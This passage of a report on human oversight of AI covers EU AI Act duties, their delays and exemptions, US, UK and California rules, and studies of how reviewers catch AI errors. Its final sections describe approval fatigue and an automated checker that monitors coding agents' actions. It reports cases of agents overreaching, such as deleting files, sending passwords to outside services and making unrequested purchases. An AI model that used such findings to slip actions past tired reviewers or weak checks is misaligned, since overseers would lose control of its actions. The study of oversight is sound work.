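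The old duty already required only an organisation's best efforts, so one badly informed employee did not prove a breach. An inspector could still ask whether a clinic's training was sufficient for doctors who prescribe with the model's help. The amendment removed that test of sufficiency, so the clinic can now answer that it ran a course which supported their learning, regardless of what they learned. Neither version requires the clinic to teach its patients anything.

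The weaker Article 4 should matter less for high-risk systems once Article 26 begins to apply, because Article 26 separately requires competent and trained reviewers.

### High-risk duties that do not yet apply

The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13, 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems in sensitive fields such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by product law, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

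Even after those dates, the duties will apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly. If one unit was sold before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. An employer could therefore buy a CV-screening tool in 2030 and have no duties under Article 26 if the developer first sold the tool in November 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed significantly. The exemption and the 2030 deadline qualify the statement in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) that the Act will take full effect in 2028.

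Medical AI may get a further exception. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection and can replace some of the Act's requirements. It can limit Articles 13 and 14 in this way, but not Article 26. A clinic could therefore keep its full duty to assign competent reviewers while medical-device law covers part of the developer's duty to design the system for them.

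### Who must deal with automation bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, in this case automation bias. They find that only the developer has an explicit duty to help reviewers remain aware of this bias, although the developer controls only some of its causes, such as the interface and the instructions. Tiredness, heavy workloads, difficult tasks and the way an organisation holds people accountable can also lead reviewers to accept wrong answers, and these are largely under the deployer's control.

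Laux and Ruschemeier would close this gap by interpretation. They argue that because Article 26 requires "necessary" training and support, deployers should have to address automation bias as far as they control its causes. This reading is sensible, since reviewers who are too tired to think have not been properly supported. But it is an inference, because Article 26 does not mention automation bias, and no court can have enforced it because the article does not yet apply. The 2026 amendments require the Commission's forthcoming guidelines on high-risk duties to cover Article 26 as well as the developer's requirements, so the guidelines could address workload and incentives directly.

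A second weakness of Article 14 is that it refers to awareness of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. A developer might comply by adding a notice about this tendency, but the notice would not give a hurried doctor more time. Shorter shifts could reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that the article also requires oversight to be effective, so developers should have to show that their measures work.

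Article 14 warns against overreliance but does not mention underreliance, so fear of fines could lead developers to encourage reviewers to reject the system's output too often. Rejecting good advice would then harm the deployer and the person affected. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this harm to keep humans in charge of decisions.

A system can influence decisions through the bias and still be exempt from the high-risk rules. Article 6 exempts some systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The developer decides whether the exemption applies, but must document its reasoning and register the system. A tool meant only to double-check a recruiter's decision may change the recruiter's mind, yet Article 14 would not apply because the tool is officially not high-risk.

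### Testing whether oversight complies

It would be difficult to prove that automation bias caused a bad decision. A doctor who accepted one wrong dose recommendation may have been biased, badly informed or unlucky. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who study the working conditions and records, for example to see whether reviewers approved decisions faster than they could have read them.

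People sometimes disagree about whether a decision was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose developer promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise, but picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer who lets the result stand may have trusted the system too much, or may reasonably have decided that seven selections are too few to judge it by.

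An auditor can test the oversight arrangement before harm occurs. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with experiments. A checklist might cover whether reviewers have had training and whether a stop button exists. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has more probing questions for hiring systems, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether the system offers several alternatives instead of a single prediction. Checklists take little effort, but a company can answer every question well and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

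In an experiment, the auditor checks whether reviewers find and correct faulty outputs. Suppose an auditor plants 20 errors among 200 job applications and the reviewers catch 14. The catch rate is 70%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be between about 48% and 85%. A more precise estimate requires more planted errors and more of the reviewers' time, and the auditor may have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. The Act does not specify what catch rate is good enough.

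Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment when its results are unclear. But a bad arrangement can still produce clear results on the checklist. It would be safer to require at least a small experiment wherever a missed error could seriously hurt someone, even when the checklist's results are clear.

### The European standard on human oversight

Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. Companies do not have to follow them, but a company that complies with a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers once the EU has published a reference to it in the Official Journal. The relevant draft is prEN 18229-3, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the page for the draft from the German standards institute DIN, gives a publication date of 7 August 2026 and a public comment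 deadline of 7 October 2026.

The draft's table of contents, also published by DIN, lists one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. That goes beyond the wording of Article 14, but the two clauses together take up less than a page and probably leave the test method open. Other clauses cover overloaded reviewers, training material, and oversight measures that the deployer carries out. DIN says the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It can require a developer to tell a clinic what good oversight involves, but it doesn't give anyone the power to shorten shifts at the clinic.

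The final text of the oversight standard could arrive quickly. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional measure for delayed AI standards, to skip the formal vote when the public enquiry goes well and to leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, criticism of its short clauses on automation bias may not change the first edition. In the meantime, national authorities have issued their own advice, such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency.

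### Britain, the US government and California

The AI Act's oversight duties do not apply yet, but the EU's data protection law already limits significant decisions based *solely* on automated processing. In the SCHUFA credit-scoring case, the Court of Justice considered whether an automated score had decisively determined the outcome, even though a person at the bank had the formal power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet every oversight duty in the AI Act and still be making what data protection law counts as automated decisions.

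Britain inherited the same rule and has since rewritten it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, had already said in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and that they should weigh it against other relevant information. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed its outputs, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. Agreement alone is weak evidence of poor review, since good reviewers of an accurate system will also agree with it most of the time.

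In the US, Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies but not private companies. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. As in the EU, a system can fall into this category whether or not a human oversees it. Agencies must train the people who operate such a system to interpret its output and manage its risks, and must also provide suitable human oversight. Education and review are therefore separate duties of the same deployer. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt these practices and requires them to stop using high-impact systems that do not comply, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use.

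California's privacy regulator has written the most concrete definition of the three. Its rules on automated decisions cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without "human involvement". To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

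In California and Britain, a decision with enough human involvement is exempt from the rules on automated decisions, whereas the AI Act and the US memorandum include human involvement among their requirements. An exemption gives businesses a reason to appoint capable reviewers, but also a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. A Californian lender whose staff spend 20 seconds on each application could easily show that they have the authority to change a decision, but would find it harder to show that they analyse the applications.

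## How well people catch errors in AI outputs

If the Californian lender's staff spent ten minutes on each application instead of 20 seconds, that would probably satisfy the regulator, but the lender still wouldn't know whether the review improved its decisions. Reviewers can correct a system's wrong answers and can also overrule its right ones, so the value of the review depends on how often they do each.

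### When review improves on the AI alone

A person reviewing an AI output looks at it, judges it, and then accepts or overrides it. A doctor who sees the model's suggested dose first may never work out their own. A doctor who does may still assume the model's dose is more likely to be right, or may replace a wrong dose with another wrong one.

Final accuracy depends on three numbers: the AI's accuracy (*a*), the chance that the final answer is right when the AI is right (*k*, for "keep"), and the chance that the final answer is right when the AI is wrong (*c*, for "correct"):

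final accuracy = *a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *c*.

In a hypothetical clinic, doctors keep 97% of a model's right answers and correct 30% of its wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, final accuracy is 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.903, slightly better than the model alone. If the developer then improves the model's accuracy to 95%, final accuracy rises to 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.9365, which is worse than the model alone. The doctors review just as well as before, but they have fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that they might wrongly change.

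Review improves on the AI alone only when reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, that is, when (1 − *a*) × *c* is greater than *a* × (1 − *k*). For these doctors, the two are equal when the model is right about 91% of the time. If the model were right 99% of the time, their review would help only if they changed fewer than about three in a thousand right answers to wrong ones.

On yes-or-no questions, reviewers improve on the AI if more than half of their overrides are right, because overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one. A deployer that logs overrides and later learns the correct answers can check this.

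*k* and *c* are fixed in the formula, but *c* could fall as *a* rises, because the errors a better model still makes are the hardest to spot.

### Telling good advice from bad

A clinic worried about overreliance might tell its doctors to trust the model less. Suppose they then correct 50% of its wrong answers instead of 30%, but keep only 88% of its right ones instead of 97%. If the model is right 90% of the time, final accuracy falls from 0.903 to 0.842, even though the doctors catch more errors. If they corrected 50% of the wrong answers and still kept 97% of the right ones, accuracy would rise to 0.923.

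A study of how well people catch AI errors also has to measure how they treat correct advice, because someone who rejected all advice would catch every error. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, measured both. They put 38 doctors in a mock hospital ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor prescribed drugs for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then saw dosing advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written the advice and made it dangerous for two of the six patients. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

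These doctors could clearly tell dangerous recommendations from safe ones. But if only 1 in 100 recommendations were dangerous, then out of 1,000 they would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Stopping safe advice isn't always a mistake, since nobody knows the ideal doses for sepsis, but it takes time and may teach staff to ignore the system. The dangerous doses were extreme and the doctors were under no time pressure, so doctors on a busy ward would probably catch fewer than 83% of subtler errors. Eye tracking of half the doctors showed that they looked more at dangerous advice but did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor any more often. They seem to have judged the advice mostly by what they already knew.

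An earlier experiment, published by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, had much worse results. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 46%. On those 40 images, these rates work out to an overall accuracy of about 62% for the least experienced group and 71% for the most experienced, barely better than the 70% accuracy of the suggestions alone.

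*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses that still need confirming. One reason for caution is that a low *c* does not prove the AI misled anyone, because people may find the same cases hard without it.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) can separate errors caused by AI advice from errors people would have made anyway, because their participants also worked without AI. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. On the items the AI got wrong, the trained tutors were right 48% of the time when working alone, 34% when they saw the AI's verdict, and 25% when the verdict came with written reasons. The wrong advice lowered their accuracy, but they would have misjudged about half of these items even without it.

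### Seven sets of medical decisions

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, collected records from seven datasets in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Their counts are detailed enough to calculate *k* and *c*.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone (*a*) | *k* | *c* | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
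| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.66 | 77% |
| Heart tracings (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 0.83 | 0.29 | 66% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 0.84 | 0.49 | 78% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 0.90 | 0.39 | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 0.90 | 0.63 | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 0.95 | 0.42 | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 88% |

Doctors working with the AI did better than doctors or the AI alone in the last three tasks, where doctors were already slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, where the AI was more accurate, doctors improved with its help but still scored lower than the AI alone.

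The knee study shows that reviewers can catch most of an AI's errors and still make its results worse. The radiologists corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors (203), a far larger share than in the invented clinic, but they also rejected a fifth of its right answers (249).

In the first four tasks, doctors were willing to contradict the AI but reluctant to let it correct them. In Campagner and colleagues' counts, doctors who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer at least 84% of the time, while those who had been wrong when the AI was right switched only 16–41% of the time. This pattern fits underreliance better than it fits their explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

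The design may have encouraged this reluctance, because every doctor had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Five of the seven datasets used simulated AI, whose errors may not resemble those of real systems. The other two, on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, used real AI and were among the three successes.

### Forty-six physicians and a model that cites its sources

Citing evidence ought to make a language model's answer easier for a doctor to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages behind its answer. They recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries who work in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, rated whether each passage supported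 the answer, and decided whether to change their own answer.

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one did worse. Between them they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The researchers measured reliance only in cases where it could change the result. Physicians who had been wrong adopted CORA's correct answer 64.3% of the time, and those who had been right resisted its wrong answer 64.6% of the time. If they had simply deferred to CORA, they would have had a high adoption rate and almost no resistance, so they were using some judgment.

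CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions. In the formula, the physicians had a *k* of about 0.90 and a *c* of about 0.34. They would have scored five percentage points higher by copying CORA every time.

The citations had a large effect on whom the physicians believed:

| | Adopted CORA's right answer | Resisted CORA's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physician saw a supporting citation | 76.9% | 34.8% |
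| Physician saw no supporting citation | 34.0% | 92.0% |

Physicians trusted CORA's answers more when a citation seemed to support the answer, whether it was right or wrong. With such a citation, they switched from their own answer to CORA's for 77% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Without such a citation, they switched for 34% of right answers and 8% of wrong ones.

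Still, it made sense to take the citations seriously. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when they did not. The physicians who gave up a right answer were misled by a usually reliable clue. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and physicians often missed this.

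The figure for how often physicians resisted supported wrong answers comes from only 23 decisions. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the physicians may have seen citations as supporting an answer because they already found it convincing. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the overall improvement might have come from thinking about each question twice.

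### Results from hundreds of experiments

People who work with AI often perform better than people working alone but worse than the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people using generative AI. To combine tests with different scales, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people without it. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

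The same researchers published a similar analysis in 2024, covering 106 experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. The gain over people alone was 0.64, and the loss against the better of the person or the AI alone was 0.23. The basic pattern is the same with generative AI, although the estimates are too uncertain to conclude that the loss has grown.

The 2024 results varied by task. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising advanced AI, combinations of people and AI lost accuracy on decisions but gained when creating content. They also tended to beat both partners when the person was stronger, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In one example, also cited in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Someone who is right only 55% of the time has little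 basis for deciding when to disagree with the AI.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 physicians in late 2023. The median score was 76% for physicians who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who had only conventional resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But the researchers had carefully prepared the instructions they gave GPT-4, whereas the physicians wrote their own, so some physicians who appeared to ignore good answers may never have seen them.

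The pooled figures warrant caution. Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage. The experiments also differed so much that the average is a weak guide to any particular workplace.

Most experiments also give people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 AI-advice studies from the 2024 meta-analysis. People and AI together did somewhat better in studies where participants found out whether their decisions had been right. Explanations were associated with gains when participants got this feedback and with losses when they did not. This is only a comparison between studies, but the pattern makes sense because people who never learn the outcome cannot find out which explanations to trust.

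Reviewers at work may make thousands of decisions with the same system and become more skilful or more careless over time. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials accounted for such changes.

A hospital that doesn't plan to let AI work alone may care more about whether AI helps its current staff, and patient trials of this are encouraging. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients in which doctors found a potentially precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted suspicious areas, compared with 40.4% without it. In a Swedish mammography trial with over 100,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Because both trials compared AI support with ordinary care, neither shows that staff using AI are more accurate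 than AI alone.

### Whether reviewers catch unfair decisions

An accurate system can still be unfair if its errors fall mainly on one group, or if reviewers correct errors that help people more readily than errors that hurt them. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested the second possibility on 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were right, so a fair mark was easy to work out. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the suggestion came from a colleague, and told the rest that it came from an AI grader.

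When teachers were told that an overly harsh mark came from a colleague, their final marks missed the fair mark by about 1.4 points on average. Telling them it came from AI increased this error by 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between teachers. When the mark was too lenient, the stated source made no reliable difference. Students whose work the AI undervalued would therefore be worse off than students whose work a colleague undervalued by the same amount.

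On average, the teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one, so a high opinion of AI does not explain why they deferred. The difference was smaller when the mark was harsh, and Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness made the AI seem more competent. But the teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying their choice.

The label also mattered less than the suggestion itself. Even with a list of right and wrong answers, teachers left much of the three-point error uncorrected, regardless of who had supposedly made it. They corrected lenient errors less than harsh ones, leaving an average error of nearly two points in the lenient cases.

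Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that was either fair or biased. According to the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), the professionals were just as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions, but their own prejudices still had an effect.

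The EU Policy Lab (2024) had earlier reported that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice. Both accounts can be true if the professionals gave all advice the same small weight. They would then have resisted some of the biased system's discrimination, but also some of the fair system's correction of their own discrimination.

Reviewing hiring decisions one at a time is a poor way to find a pattern of discrimination, though it may help a candidate whose application an AI system has misread. A recruiter who learns that the system has rejected one woman cannot tell from that case whether it rejects women unfairly often. An employer can detect this bias only by comparing many decisions, which can be done with a spreadsheet.

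### Overrides in child welfare and the courts

Records from public agencies that use risk scores show how officials respond to real errors with serious consequences. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores calls about possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, and staff decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied how staff responded in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and found that they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Unlike the participants in many experiments, the staff had other evidence, including what the caller had told them.

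In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues looked at racial disparities in the same county. If the county had followed the scores automatically, there would have been a 20% gap between its investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9%. The smaller gap shows that staff overrides were not just repeating the software's disparities, but it does not prove that staff chose the right families to investigate.

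Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where the state recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges were more likely to override this recommendation for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Human discretion reduced racial disparities in Allegheny County but increased them in Kentucky, so a rule that simply allows overrides could do either.

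In a 2023 working paper on bail, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking but unhelpful details. An average *c* for all reviewers would hide this difference. An agency could instead measure each reviewer's overrides and find out what the best reviewers do.

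Measuring them is difficult, though, because nobody can observe whether a defendant whom a judge kept in jail would have returned to court. The researchers had to estimate this from other judges' decisions. Algorithms are also not always better than the person they advise. In a field trial in Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk score. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues later concluded that the score had not improved the judge's decisions, and that replacing the judge with it would have made them worse. The trial involved only one judge, but it suggests that a deployer has to find out whether the person or the algorithm makes better decisions before it can know what review adds.

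### When the AI is much better than the reviewer

AI may now be far ahead of physicians in medical diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that starts with a patient's complaint, then asks questions and orders tests before reaching a diagnosis (Microsoft AI, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system was right on 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

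These figures compare AI with physicians and don't measure how well a physician would do when reviewing the AI's answers, but the formula shows how many errors the physician would need to correct. At 83.2% accuracy, the AI gives about five right answers for every wrong one, so a physician who wrongly changed 5% of the right answers would have to correct about 25% of the wrong ones to keep accuracy from falling. Physicians who solve 36% of all cases would probably solve a smaller share of the cases the AI gets wrong, and they would also have to recognise which cases those were. Until a trial shows otherwise, it would be reasonable to expect routine review to lower accuracy on cases like these.

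One argument for keeping a reviewer is that a real patient, unlike a written case, can mention something missing from the file, such as weak kidneys. Even a reviewer who is worse at diagnosis than the AI can then correct its error. Some of the Greek teachers similarly said that an AI grading students would not know that a student had been ill, or that a teacher's absence had left the class without lessons. One mentioned a girl whose family would marry her off at 12 if the school held her back. A teacher who raises that girl's mark is deliberately making it a less accurate measure of her work.

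The formula also counts every error equally, although some errors harm patients more than others. In the invented clinic with the 95% model, doctors correct 1.5 errors and introduce 2.85 for every 100 answers. Review would still be worthwhile if the corrected errors would have done, on average, at least twice as much harm as the introduced ones. The intensive-care simulation makes this plausible for extreme doses, which doctors are fairly good at stopping. It is less plausible for a wrong diagnosis that looks as sensible as the right one.

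A third reason is that a system's accuracy in a study may not hold elsewhere. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A clinic that overestimates *a* may drop a review it needs, but a clinic that keeps the review still needs to measure the system's performance. Routine use of the sepsis model had not revealed the problem, and doctors who each see a few wrong alerts can't easily tell that a system performs badly overall.

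Accountability may also justify keeping a doctor involved even if this reduces accuracy, but the affected patients should know that it does.

Checking every result is harder to justify when the task is narrow and the system's accuracy is well tested. Sánchez cites a trial of an AI system that screens people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist reading each image. In 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of those with such damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. A clinic using such a system could instead have specialists read a random sample of images before seeing the AI's answers, so that its mistakes could not influence them. Their readings would show whether the system was still accurate.

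## How well people approve or stop the actions of AI agents

An AI agent can delete a file or send an email as soon as somebody clicks "approve", whereas a doctor who accepts a wrong answer from a model may still notice the error before the patient takes the drug. Most of the evidence on how carefully people review agents' actions before approving them comes from programmers using coding agents.

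### From a prompt to a standing rule

A programmer might ask an agent to repair a piece of software. The agent reads some files and then proposes a command, such as one to delete a folder of old results. The program that runs the agent pauses and shows the command to the programmer. If the programmer allows it, the command runs and the agent goes on to its next step. If the programmer refuses, the agent has to find another way. The programmer can often also click "don't ask again", which saves the choice as a standing rule for similar commands.

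A standing rule can allow far more than the programmer intended. A rule that lets an agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything, because the agent can write the program itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of the people who used the command-line version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule allowing some typed commands. Many of these rules were about as broad as the Python one. The paper also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

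Approving an agent's actions differs from checking answers partly because agents take so many actions. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed 13 million sessions from June 2026 with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The sessions contained 761 million calls to a model, or about 59 each, and nearly every call involved using a tool. Only some of those actions would need approval, but a user can still face dozens of approval requests in a long session.

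Dangerous requests are also rare. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who approved everything unread would be right 99.9% of the time, so the accuracy formula used for medical review is of little use here. The user would also get almost no practice at recognising danger. Users want the work to continue, and refusing a command delays it immediately, whereas the harm from approving a bad one comes later, if at all. This leads to approval fatigue, in which users become less attentive as they answer many requests that are nearly all harmless.

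Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide whether to approve an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found 105 in which user review was part of the problem. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. A request to run a script called "setup.py", for example, looks routine but does not show what the script does.

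### The 1,053-tester experiment

Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that alone doesn't prove that they are careless. To measure attention directly, the company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, knowing they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

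Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated check, a second model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The company's counts are detailed enough to show how far the two overlapped:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

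If either the tester or the check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands. Adding testers to the check would therefore have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%, assuming testers would have read just as carefully if they had known about the check.

The testers were least useful on the commands that the check missed. They refused only 5% of these, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, people would have to read about 175,000 prompts to stop one dangerous command that the check had missed, which would take more than 240 hours at five seconds a prompt.

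Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed about the same. This looks like approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned when that command appeared.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check the default in its product. None of the testers' own files were at risk, and they might have read more carefully on a project they cared about. The study did not report how often testers or the check would have blocked harmless commands. In an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, so it probably did not reach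 89% by blocking nearly everything.

The company's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. The company had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, judging how much harm each contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose the mode themselves, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often such harm occurs in ordinary use.

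People do much better in experiments where bad requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of this overreach. They had few prompts to review, and each described the action in plain language. The tasks and people differ too much for an exact comparison with Anthropic's testers, but the difference in results is roughly what one would expect if people pay less attention when bad requests are rare and prompts are repetitive.

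### What developers say they do

Developers' own accounts also suggest that many approve requests without reading them closely. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

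Developers who carefully review an AI agent's code do not seem to review its actions more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including running destructive commands and reading secret files. Sixty-four per cent often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not reliably lower than the 67% among the rest. A developer who inspects every line of the finished program can still miss that the agent sent a password to an outside service, because that may leave no trace in the code.

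Knowing about the risks did not help either. Of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly. This is discouraging for user education that only tells people a danger exists.

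### From approval to supervision

Users can also stop an agent by interrupting it while it works. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people used Claude Code. The Decoder reported that new users let all actions run without approval in about 20% of sessions. The share was over 40% among people with at least 750 previous sessions, according to *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of the study. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

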